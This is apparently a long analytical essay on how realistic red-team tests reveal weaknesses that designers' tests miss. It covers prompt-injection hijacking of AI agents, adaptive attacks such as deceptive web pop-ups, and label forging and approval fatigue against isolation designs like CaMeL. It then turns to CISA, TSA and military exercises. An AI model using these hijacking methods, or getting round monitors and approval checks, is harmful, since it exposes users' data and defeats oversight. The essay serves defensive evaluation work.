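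The share of human attempts that succeeded was much lower, mostly under 15 per cent, but it is a poor measure of the defences. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3 per cent of attempts succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8 per cent with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Each of these comparisons used a single task, and the people who attacked the defended version may have been more skilled or persistent than those who attacked the undefended one. Nasr and colleagues point out that beginners and people who repeatedly submit the same attempt can lower the average. A few of the published rates are 0.0 per cent, although Nasr and colleagues state that competitors beat every challenge. These rates may be rounded or reflect the competition's stricter rule that the agent also had to finish the user's task.

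Automated attackers also have a weakness, because they optimise for a score rather than the attack's actual goal. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker scored highly in a way that gave no evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The participants succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A set of old attacks that worked on weak models is therefore a poor test of a strong one.

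### A government test of one agent

CAISI had measured the gap on a single model before the twelve-defence study. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, tested agents running on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest of AgentDojo's fixed injections succeeded only 11 per cent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for the model, and the best of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

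The red teamers developed their attacks on a random selection of office tasks and measured success on others they had set aside, so the attacks' success was not limited to the tasks used to develop them. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about where an agent is deployed.

CAISI also tested what happens when an attacker keeps trying. It chose five goals for the attacker, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent after one attempt at each goal and 80 per cent after 25. About a fifth of the attacks failed all 25 times, which would almost never happen if every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success. The agent therefore resisted some attacks consistently and others only by chance. The average also hides large differences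 between goals. Stealing the files had a low success rate but would do far more damage than the harmless email.

The test covered only one model, which was old by 2026, and it measured the model's own resistance rather than an added defence. It is still good evidence about the gap between fixed and adaptive tests, because the same agent faced both kinds of attack on the same benchmark.

### Later measurements of the gap

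Studies from 2026 also found a gap, but its size depends heavily on what they compared. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defence. On one small model, the average rose from 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. On another, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Some of the rise may come from the choice of test cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones, to save money, ran on 40 of the more vulnerable cases.

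*Self-Evolving Defense* allows a better comparison because it also reports results without a defence. Its experiments used Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, to protect an agent running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The guard cut the success rate of two sets of fixed harmful requests from about 26 per cent each to 2.8 and 8.2 per cent. It did much less against two adaptive attacks, whose success rates fell from 50 to 39.9 per cent and from 98 to 97.9 per cent.

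Changing the model made more difference than adding the guard. The same attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time against undefended DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 19 per cent of the time against undefended Kimi K3. A measured gap is therefore specific to the combination of model, defence and attack tested.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested agents that click and type on websites for a user. They added pop-ups to copies of ordinary web pages, such as a notice that the user's session had expired. Each pop-up looked innocent, but its button led to a fake sign-in page, a request for permissions or a harmful download. The button's destination was visible in the page's code but not in the screenshot. They first used a fixed version of each pop-up, then let a language model revise it for up to ten rounds in response to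 the defence.

One type of agent sees both a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and links. When a defence called SnapGuard protected this type of agent, the fixed attack pages succeeded 15.9 per cent of the time and the revised ones 80.6 per cent. SnapGuard had raised nearly all its alarms because the pages looked simple, and an attacker can change how a page looks.

Most of the other defences had no such drop because they had already failed against the fixed pages. Those pages succeeded 89.3 per cent of the time with no defence and at least 87 per cent of the time with most defences. Yet several defences had stopped nearly all the attacks in an older benchmark, whose pop-ups openly state what the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues call their fixed pages non-adaptive because they didn't tailor them to any one defence. But they designed the pages to exploit an assumption many of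 the defences share, that the danger will be visible on the screen. Knowing that assumption was enough to defeat most of the defences, and ten rounds of revision added little.

### Defences that lost little

A small gap between fixed and adaptive results can mean that a defence is robust or that it was weak from the start. In the same experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the attack success rate against DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, rose from 70.4 to 74.1 per cent when attackers adapted. The rise was small because DeAction had stopped few of the fixed attacks. It also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. For agents that see only the screenshot, the attack success rate rose much more, from 60.9 to 88.3 per cent.

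Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector on their own attack pages, after which none of the attacks succeeded. But for agents that see the list of page elements, the detector's false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1 to 76.7 per cent. The figures they give for the detector before retraining are those for the fixed pages, so it seems that no attacker got the chance to adapt to the retrained detector.

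Two of the 2026 papers propose defences that did well against adaptive attacks. RETA trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. Another model generates the attacks used in training and is rewarded for varying them. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA more than 10 per cent of the time. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) writes a new rule whenever an attack succeeds, so the defence also changes during the test. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two adaptive attacks succeeded 7.8 and 17.8 per cent of the time against SED, compared with 39.9 and 97.9 per cent against Llama Guard 3.

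RETA and SED both address a plausible cause of the earlier failures, and their designers tested them with adaptive attacks. But the designers of most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also run adaptive attacks. The RETA and SED results are a reason for someone else to attack both defences, and until that happens, they deserve about as much confidence as the earlier self-reported results did.

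### Limits enforced outside the model

The best candidates for an exception are designs like Progent, which restrict what the model can do rather than making it harder to manipulate. CaMeL, another such design, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text and tracks where each piece of data came from. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, with no successful injections of the kind it is meant to stop. An undefended agent completed 84 per cent.

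Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their study. In most of their scenarios, attacks on these designs were bound to fail, because the agent decides what to do before it reads the attacker's text. This is a strength, but the approach suits only some tasks. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it mentions to a calendar, the agent has to act on what a stranger wrote. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these defences on tasks like this, where the plan depends at least partly on untrusted text.

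*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system with two kinds of protection, one proven and one tested. A program outside the model uses only trusted inputs to decide which operation to run and whether to allow any action. Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text can't change those decisions, even under adaptive attack, provided the program and the labels it receives are correct. Such text can still influence what the model writes, and he could only measure the protection against that. Injections succeeded 6 per cent of the time in a test on unseen examples and 13 per cent under adaptive attack, roughly double the rate. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher who tested his own system.

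The labels are an obvious first target. Most of these systems label whatever the user types as trusted, so an attacker can get a malicious document labelled as trusted by persuading the user to paste it in. Some systems ask the user to approve risky actions, but people who must approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Information can also leak indirectly. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks in its own system, one of which the attacker triggers by causing an error.

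In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues found that designers had tested these systems mostly on static benchmarks. The exceptions included adaptive attacks on Progent, run by its designers and by Narisetty and colleagues, and a newer benchmark that retested Progent and CaMeL on harder tasks. Nobody had yet tested the whole group with independent adaptive attacks of the kind that broke the twelve earlier defences. Narisetty and colleagues proposed a test in which the attacker would know the rules and try to forge the origin of data, trick users into approving actions and find indirect leaks. The testers would record how many attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes and how often it has to ask the user for permission.

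## What have realistic tests of working defences found?

Laboratory tests of AI defences usually leave out the people who would have to notice and stop an attack. A red team that attacks an office network or an airport checkpoint in daily use also tests the staff, while they are busy with other work. It also finds weaknesses that no designer planned, such as a password that nobody has changed for eight years. Few organisations publish the results, and most detailed accounts are about computer networks.

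### A federal agency that had no warning

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, helps defend the government's civilian networks. In 2023 its red team spent about eight months testing a large federal agency, which CISA's July 2024 advisory does not name. For the first five months the team imitated hackers working for a foreign state. The defenders had no notice of the test, so they worked as they would on any other day. In the last three months the two sides met regularly to go through the results and improve the agency's defences.

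The red team entered one part of the network through a public web server that lacked a security update, and entered the main office network after an employee fell for a deceptive email. Over the following months it took full control of the office network, reached the agency's most sensitive systems and crossed into another government organisation's network. According to CISA, the defenders never detected the team during this phase.

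The agency's security software did catch several of the team's tools, and even quarantined the program that came with the deceptive email. But reading the software's alerts wasn't always part of the defenders' daily routine. Some system administrators also noticed strange traffic and investigated it for weeks, while the security operations centre, which was responsible for spotting intrusions, knew nothing about it. The administrators worked on machines that the red team controlled, so the team could watch them and move its tools elsewhere. One afternoon a faulty tool produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic, which the agency's monitoring did not flag as unusual. The team even switched to a wider and often cruder set of methods to attract attention. After five months, the team itself told the security operations centre about the test.

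CISA attributes much of this to detection based on known signs of earlier attacks, such as file names or server addresses. The design-time assumption is that new attackers will resemble earlier ones. After finding one of the red team's programs, the defenders wrote rules that caught several similar programs but nothing from the team's six other sets of tools.

The agency's defenders "were accustomed to catching internal red teams" that used particular methods, but an attacker with different methods got past nearly all their detection. This is close to a comparison between a familiar test and an unfamiliar one against the same defenders, but the advisory gives no scores for the earlier tests, so the size of the gap is unknown.

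The defenders also made narrower assumptions. They did not monitor one kind of outgoing traffic because they believed their parent organisation was monitoring it. Investigators trusted file dates that the red team had altered, so they misjudged when the intrusion had happened. As Padgett had remarked after the 1997 exercise, people still assumed that what they read on a screen was correct.

One control, a system for managing accounts, worked well where the agency had applied it. It blocked several common ways of misusing stolen credentials, and CISA acknowledges that it hampered the red team. The team got round it partly by using accounts that nobody had enrolled in it. Two of these gave wide control of the network and had passwords more than eight years old. A test of the system alone could have given it a good score while missing the accounts outside it.

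An organisation may have little time to act on a finding. The red team promptly told its contacts at the agency about the missing update on the web server, but the agency took more than two weeks to install it and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly. About two weeks after the team got in, someone added a ready-made attack on the flaw to a popular public hacking toolkit. CISA also found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw. It does not make clear whether this happened at the agency or elsewhere, but in either case the red team had used a weakness that real attackers also use.

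### Two organisations attacked at the same time

In August 2026 CISA published *A Tale of Two SOCs* (security operations centres), an advisory about simultaneous tests of a government organisation and a water utility. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt*, and Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, describe what happened at each.

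| | Government organisation | Water utility |
|---|---|---|
| First access | Deceptive emails gave access to four computers | Deceptive emails gave access to three computers |
| Defenders' first response | None that was effective | Quarantined the computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes |
| How the test continued | The red team carried on from the computers it held | The utility gave the red team the access it had lost |
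| How far the red team got | Full control of the network, every business system it had targeted and cloud accounts | Full control of the network, sensitive business systems and cloud accounts |
| Later detection | None | Defenders isolated a machine on the route to the utility's control systems |

The two headlines differ because they describe different stages. The water utility stopped the first break-in. Insiders then gave the red team access to a computer, which turned the exercise into an assumed breach test, and from there the team took over the network. The utility's detection worked at the edge of the network but partly failed further in, and only the second stage revealed that failure.

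At the government organisation, the security software raised low- and medium-severity alerts about the red team. Starks reports that thousands of false alarms, some of higher severity, hid these alerts. Staff investigated one set of genuine alerts but could not work out who owned the server or what it was for, and marked the alerts as false. According to Paganini, the organisation had several security operations centres that could not see each other's systems, and no written procedure for escalating problems. When analysts were unsure, they waited. The red team read the security staff's email to find out whether anyone had noticed it, and nobody had.

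A test of a detection product usually records whether the product raised an alert, but not whether staff responded. Suppose a product raises an alert for 90 per cent of attacks and staff act in time on one alert in ten. The test would give a figure of 90 per cent, though the organisation would stop only 9 per cent of attacks. The tests at the government organisation and the water utility continued past the alert. The red team used similar methods in both, and the biggest difference was whether people acted.

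WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) draws the same conclusion. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting its defenders act fast, rather than to a bigger budget. It would welcome good news about a water utility, but it also lists the utility's failures. For example, some passwords were stored in readable text, and the red team reached every employee's cloud email. The defenders could catch an intruder on an office computer within minutes, but that did little to protect the cloud accounts connected to it.

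The comparison is not a clean experiment, because the government organisation used different security products in its different centres and the red team sent its emails there from a trusted internal address. A product that produces thousands of false alarms also makes it harder for people to respond, even if someone could have adjusted it to produce fewer. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig therefore goes too far in stating, in IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*, that the gap "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". The comparison is good evidence that similar attacks can have very different results depending on what happens after the alert, but it can't separate the effects of the analysts' skill, their software's settings and the authority their managers gave them.

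### Basic weaknesses at British financial firms

Under a programme called CBEST, British regulators require important financial firms to undergo red team tests on their live systems, with scenarios based on intelligence about likely attackers. The Bank of England (2025) summarised 13 of these tests, covering banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial markets. The red teams most often imitated capable state-backed groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders.

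Many of the weaknesses that let the testers through were ordinary. Firms had computers without current updates and accounts with more access than their users needed. Some employees kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders, and some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Poorly adjusted monitoring also made early detection harder, as it had at the government organisation CISA tested. These are old problems, and American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* (2025) quotes the regulators as saying that their findings "continue to highlight" gaps in the firms' foundations.

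A vulnerability scan can find a missing update and costs far less than a red team test. But neither a scan nor an ordinary audit is likely to find a helpdesk that gives a stranger a new password. In many of these cases, the assumption that fails is that staff and machines follow the firm's own rules.

The Bank of England warns that "tactical fixes alone are insufficient" and that quick repairs often leave the cause in place. For example, a firm without a reliable list of its computers can update every machine the red team used and still miss the others. The Bank therefore advises firms to check that a repair works and reduces their exposure, not just that someone has made it. It also encourages them to change testing companies between assessments, which would make defenders less likely to get used to one team's habits.

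The red teams used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test. The summary does not give the number that failed, so the success rate cannot be calculated. It also does not state how many of the 13 firms had each weakness.

The firms also rated their own work on threat intelligence above the targets set for it. Those ratings measured how well the firms gather and use information about attackers, while many of the successful attacks depended on passwords, updates and access rights. A firm could deserve a high rating for threat intelligence and still be weak in those areas, so the ratings don't prove that the firms were overconfident.

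### Weapons and mock bombs at airport checkpoints

Covert tests at US airports come closest to showing how much depends on who runs the test. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers and tests its own screeners. Its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, also has an independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG). In spring 2015 its auditors posed as passengers and tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through checkpoints. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that screeners missed the items in 67 of 70 tests, or nearly 96 per cent.

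The figure came from officials who had been briefed on the results, and the government never meant to publish it. WTVR's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015), a CNN report, adds that government officials confirmed the figure. The number of airports is less certain, since ABC wrote of dozens but The Washington Times (2015) later put it at eight.

The Inspector General, John Roth, told Congress in November 2015 that his office had designed its tests to examine whole checkpoints "in real world conditions", not separate parts of them. He found failures of equipment, procedures and people, with consistent results across every airport. A case described by Fortune (2015) shows why testing the parts separately could mislead. An undercover agent set off a metal detector, which would have counted as a success in a test of the detector alone, but the officers who then searched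 him missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

Zenko points out in *How Not to Red Team* that, by Roth's own account, the auditors had no specialised background or training. Since they nearly always got through, their lack of training makes the result more worrying. If they had failed, it would have been a serious weakness in the test, because a skilled attacker might still have succeeded.

Later in 2015 TSA gave its screeners an eight-hour class on the threats they face and the reasons for their equipment and procedures. About 98 per cent had completed it by the end of the fiscal year, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2017 the Inspector General's office ran another covert test. Its report was classified, but *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* (Smith, 2017) says a source told ABC News that the failure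 rate was about 80 per cent. That might be a modest improvement, or the 2017 tests might have been easier. In June 2019 the Inspector General's office told Congress that its four covert tests since 2014 had found "persistent and troubling problems" (DHS OIG, 2019).

TSA tests its screeners in several ways, including a covert programme that sends role players through working checkpoints with prohibited items. It also hired an independent contractor to test screeners covertly, and GAO reported that the contractor's results indicated TSA's own figures probably overstated the screeners' performance. This is the most direct comparison among the published cases, because both sets of tests were covert and concerned the same agency's screeners. TSA was still looking for the cause when GAO reported. The role players may have been easy to recognise or may have carried items that were easy to find,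 but GAO's account does not establish whether either was the cause.

A covert test can also be run realistically but use much less realistic attacks. For GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), auditors watched 26 covert tests and examined how TSA chose them. One of the two offices that ran tests used the agency's annual risk assessment, which describes likely threats. The other relied largely on its officials' professional judgement, HSToday reports. Experienced officials may judge well, but they can overlook the same threats as the screening procedures they know. GAO concluded that TSA had limited assurance that it was testing against the most likely threats.

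GAO found that the tests had improved, but TSA had trouble acting on the results. At a 2019 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, a member quoted GAO's finding that covert tests had identified nine vulnerabilities since 2015 and that TSA had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. GAO recommended that TSA set deadlines for dealing with the weaknesses it finds.

### Automated attacks on company networks

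Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) promotes an annual report by Picus, a security company that sells attack simulation software. The report covers simulations in working company networks during the first half of 2026. Defences blocked 69 per cent of the simulated actions overall. In separate tests that began inside the network, as if an intruder had already got in, they blocked 37 per cent. Only 14 per cent of the simulated attacks produced an alert, and the figures do not show whether anyone responded.

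In a comparison directly relevant to known-bad detection, Picus tried several ways of stealing credentials with the same well-known program. Defences blocked the best-known way 94 per cent of the time, a second way 17 per cent and a third 3 per cent. The 94 per cent figure came from one known version of the program, so even a small change to the program could lower the rate.

These data come from a vendor that profits if readers conclude they need more testing. The article does not give the number of organisations or trials behind each percentage. The 69 and 37 per cent figures also come from different kinds of test, so the difference between them does not measure how much weaker the inner defences are. If the figures are right, the comparison between the three ways of using one program is more informative, because Picus describes the goal and the networks as the same in each case.

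### Which tests become public

These cases cannot show how often working defences fail, because CISA's tests for critical infrastructure operators are voluntary and, as Starks notes, the agency has published few of them. GRC Report's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose a Divide in How Security Teams Respond* reports that both organisations in the August 2026 pair requested their tests and that CISA wrote the advisory in coordination with them. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes another test that an infrastructure operator requested and then helped turn into a public advisory.

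It's hard to know which way this biases the evidence. An organisation that asks for a red team may take security more seriously than most, or it may already suspect that something is wrong. The February 2023 advisory (CISA, 2023) described the target's defences as mature, yet CISA's red team still gained lasting access and moved between several sites. That suggests careful organisations can fail these tests too, but one case can't show how often they do. CISA can test federal agencies without their permission, so the 2023 test of the federal agency may be less affected by volunteering. However, that test became public only through an advisory that CISA drafted with the agency.

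Published tests are also skewed towards failure, because advisories are written to teach lessons and a test in which little went wrong offers fewer of them. Leaked results are skewed even more strongly. If airport screeners had missed three items out of 70 instead of 67, the figure would probably not have reached ABC News. The water utility test is unusual among published tests because the defenders did their job well, and even there CISA had to let the red team back in to complete the exercise.

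The cases also seldom include a designers' test of the same control for comparison. The advisory on the federal agency reports that defenders used to catch internal red teams, but not how often. GAO reported that TSA's own figures for the airports were probably too high, but not by how much. Laboratory researchers can measure the results of both kinds of test by attacking copies of the same system. An organisation with a working network could make a similar comparison by recording how well its defenders do against the usual internal tests before an unfamiliar red team arrives.

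## Which conditions does a realistic test have to get right?

Even a red team that is independent of the defenders can produce a misleading result if the rules of the test repeat the designers' assumptions. The table lists eight conditions that the rules set, even if no one chose them deliberately. The attacker's skill and resources also matter, but they raise separate questions.

| Condition | What a designers' test usually assumes | Realistic setting | False conclusion if the setting is wrong |
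|---|---|---|---|
| Notice given to defenders | Defenders know the date, and perhaps the scenario | Only the few people who supervise the test know about it | "The guards respond quickly", when only forewarned guards do |
| What attackers know | Attackers know only what the designers expect | Attackers know what a real one could see, look up, buy or hear from an insider | "Nobody would find this", or, if testers know too much, "anybody could" |
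| Scope | The attacker confronts the control itself | Testers may use any route to the goal, including staff, suppliers and partners | "The building is secure", when only the front desk is |
| Live system or copy | A clean copy behaves like the original | Testers attack the live system, or a copy with its real settings, old accounts and daily traffic | "It works here", when it works in the laboratory |
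| Time allowed | A few days in office hours are enough | Testers have as long as a real attacker would spend, at any hour | "They couldn't get in", when they ran out of time |
| Freedom to change method | Attackers keep to a fixed list | Testers choose their methods and change them as they learn | "It stops attackers", when it stops the list |
| Independence of the attackers | The people who built or run the control can test it fairly | Testers and referees gain nothing from a pass | "It passed", when nobody tried the weak spots |
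| How success is scored | The control succeeds if it blocks an attack or raises an alert | The score depends on whether attackers reached their goal, who stopped them and how many false alarms there were | "It caught 90 per cent", when staff ignored most of the alerts |

Keeping a test secret is hard. Someone has to know about it, if only to stop the police from arresting the testers, and anyone who knows may tell a colleague. Defenders can also work out when a test is coming if the schedule is predictable, such as when the red team comes in the last week of every quarter.

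Testers should know whatever a real attacker could find out. If the client doesn't want to pay for weeks of research, it can give the testers the relevant documents, ask them to note which ones they used, and check afterwards whether an outsider could have learned the same things. If an outsider couldn't have, any weakness the testers found is still real, but an insider is the most likely to exploit it.

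Owners tend to limit a test's scope to what they control. In a rented office, the cleaners, the landlord and the company that monitors the alarm may all be able to let a thief in, and none of them works for the tenant. The tenant can't authorise an attack on another company, so some of them will be left out of the test unless they agree to take part. The testers should list any that are left out as untested.

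A copy of a system is usually tidier than the original because it leaves out forgotten accounts. CISA's red team used two such accounts to gain wide control of a federal agency's network. A copy is still the right place to test an attack that might break something.

Some limits on time and method are unavoidable, since testers have to obey the law and few clients will pay for a year of observation. Before the test starts, the organisers should record each rule that a real attacker wouldn't obey, because the test can't measure what an attacker could do by breaking it. They should also agree on the scoring by then, so that the two sides don't dispute the result if, for example, a tester reaches the server room but a cleaner reports her on the way out.

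Organisers who set out to run a realistic test can still reintroduce design-time assumptions through its rules, as happened at a nuclear weapons plant, in a war game and in a well-known series of product tests.

### Guards who had seen the attacks

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. In the early 2000s, a live test of its guards against mock attackers cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the site simulated attacks on a computer and used live tests to check some of the results.

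On 26 June 2003 the guards faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and eventually called in the U.S. Department of Energy's inspector general. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), the inspector general's report, reported that two of the participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others to do. But the inspectors watched the same simulations and saw that certain events revealed which attack was beginning.

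The site had wanted realistic data for its security plan, but the inspectors called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them. If guards win fights that a model predicted they would lose, the model may have underestimated them, and a live test is a good way to find that out. After the leak, nobody could tell whether these guards had won because of their skill or because of what they had learned in advance. The prediction was still useful, because without it four wins out of four might have looked like good news. Other organisations can also write down what they expect before a test begins.

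The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that test details had leaked as far back as the mid-1980s, including which building and even which wall the attackers would choose. The inspectors heard that guards had disabled the sensors that register a simulated fatal shot, either by taking out the batteries or by smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline. Six or seven extra armed guards also allegedly used to wait on stand-by during tests.

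The inspectors considered this testimony compelling, but they found no documents to support or refute it. Two employees of the guard company, Wackenhut, denied passing on secret information. They said the company trained its guards on the plant's most vulnerable areas, which the tests also targeted, so a guard might mistake ordinary preparation for a leak. This plausibly explains some of the claims, but not the sensors. One of the two knew of tampering years earlier, and said the company had acted when it caught someone. A Wackenhut official also acknowledged the stand-by guards. The company's remedy was to record where everyone was at a given moment and start the exercise from those positions.

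Wackenhut helped plan the tests that its own guards would face, and part of its fee depended on how the department rated its work. The inspector general asked the department to consider whether one company should both supply the guards and help plan their tests.

Y-12 had another leak in 2012, when inspectors came to test the guards after a real security breach. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) examines the leak. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government emailed the test to the plant's main contractor, which forwarded it to the guard company. Shift captains and their subordinates used it as a "training aid". They told investigators they hadn't noticed the heading, "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". The email had not specifically told the recipient to keep the test secret.

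### A war game that Blue had to win

In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command spent $250 million on Millennium Challenge, a war game that combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres and involved about 13,500 service members. It was meant to assess new ideas about fighting, mainly "rapid decisive operations". Blue represented US forces in 2007, and Red, commanded by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, represented a hostile state in the Gulf. According to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), the head of the command, General Buck Kernan, promised "free play" and told reporters that Red could win.

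Blue opened with an ultimatum that Red's leaders could not accept. Van Riper expected an invasion, so he struck first with missiles launched from land, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, and with speedboats full of explosives. In five or ten minutes, Red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. The controllers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise with tighter limits on Red.

Van Riper (2002) listed those limits in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. Red could not start a significant attack between nine at night and nine in the morning, because the organisers lacked the staff for a night shift. By 29 July the night rules for land forces included the line "Red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may". That day the exercise director began sending orders directly to Van Riper's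 chief of staff. The controllers had Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could strike them. The director refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons, saying they didn't suit the character he was playing.

The controllers scripted more of the exercise in August. Blue could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, so the controllers told Red to script a surrender on two of them. When Blue's sensors failed to find the Red commander in the simulation, the controllers scripted his location every day until a raid killed him on the date they had planned. Blue also fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than it could have had in 2007, even if the manufacturer had delivered them a year early.

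Kernan gave the organisers' account at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said the event was an experiment with concepts and that Van Riper had wrongly judged it as an exercise. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. A real commander whose landing zone was contaminated would have waited or landed elsewhere, but these troops could do neither, so the controllers ruled the chemicals out. Kernan also thought Red had an unfair advantage because Van Riper knew when Blue would have to do certain things. Van Riper wrote in his report that the organisers had cut his computer's links to Blue's data.

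Kernan also explained the sinking. The real ships in the manoeuvres had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved its fleet to match. The simulated ships therefore sat within sight of land, whereas the Navy would normally have kept them over the horizon. The controllers had also switched off the ships' self-defence systems in the model, which kept shooting at civilian traffic.

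If Kernan is right, the sinking is weak evidence that a real fleet would have sunk in ten minutes, because the rules had put Blue in an unrealistic position too. Van Riper partly answers this. When the experienced naval officer who had assessed the damage for the game learned that Blue's missiles had been unable to shoot down air-launched weapons, he removed every hit from the air and found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer. But he did not recalculate the losses with the fleet back over the horizon.

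Refloating the ships in Millennium Challenge was reasonable, since thousands of troops were waiting for their part of the exercise. Zenko defends the decision on similar grounds in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. In one of CISA's 2026 tests, its team also needed a way back in after a water utility shut it out. However, a restart begins a new test, and the result of the old one should stand. The Millennium Challenge controllers recorded only four ships as destroyed. By Van Riper's account, they chose that number so that Blue would have enough ships left to continue.

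Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance. But according to the command's own report, which Zenko quotes, Red's free play was eventually "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". Both can be true if the scripting began only after the game went wrong. Either way, Blue's victory is not evidence that its methods would beat an enemy who was free to respond.

The command could still learn things that didn't depend on the enemy, such as whether a general could plan an operation with 400 people from an aircraft in flight. Kernan put forward only two of the four main concepts as ready. But according to Zenko, officials emphasised to the press that the exercise had validated every major concept.

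### A product test with the attackers announced

MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. Since 2019 it has used the catalogue to test commercial software that watches computers for signs of an intruder. It imitates known groups of attackers step by step. In 2024, for example, it imitated North Korean hackers and two ransomware gangs.

These attacks are realistic in that real criminals and spies have used them, but giving vendors advance notice is much less realistic. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluation "a kind of open-book test" because MITRE announces the threat beforehand. According to Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, vendors in the 2024 round also got a day after the detection tests to change their settings,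 or even add new detection rules, and try again. An office that buys the same product has to detect an intruder without knowing who is coming, and it doesn't get a second attempt.

MITRE tried to make the 2024 round more realistic by adding harmless activity as background noise and counting false alarms, which Forrester considered especially useful. Techzine reports that some vendors responded by issuing alerts for all kinds of noise, which would have made their products unbearable to use in a real security centre. MITRE recorded the number of alerts, so a careful reader could spot this, but an advertisement that gave only the detection rate would hide it.

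MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the evaluations as a collaboration with each vendor, without scores or ratings, and MITRE has never claimed to rank products. In *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025), MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, says he wants vendors to upgrade their products in preparation. A vendor that studies a dangerous group for months and learns to detect it helps its customers. But buyers would be wrong to treat the result as a forecast of how the product will do against attackers nobody has announced.

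In 2025 Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from MITRE's test, and all three said they wanted to concentrate on developing their products. Clancy accepted that taking part uses a lot of staff time. He added that MITRE might have made the test too hard that year, and that it had let an annual forum with vendors lapse. An employee of CrowdStrike, a competitor that did take part, called the tests "vendor theater".

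The number of participants fell from 30 in 2022 to 11 in 2025. In 2024, about two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack steps. In 2025, Techzine reports, the average detection rate was close to 100 per cent. Part of the rise must come from which vendors left, though not all of them were weak, since Palo Alto Networks claimed perfect detection in the previous two rounds. When vendors can decide each year whether to enter, the average can rise without any product getting better.

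MITRE promised a single scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results" for 2026. These changes address scoring, but a vendor that knows which attackers to expect can still prepare for them.

### A test plan for the badge desk

The easy tests of the badge desk got most of the eight conditions wrong. The testers narrowed the scope by trying only the front door, and limited the time by coming at a quiet hour. Their forgeries were outdated, so they imitated a thief who knew less than a real one could. They also relied on the desk's own list, so they weren't independent. They did test the real desk and a real guard.

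The plan below would test the same desk, and the building around it, more realistically.

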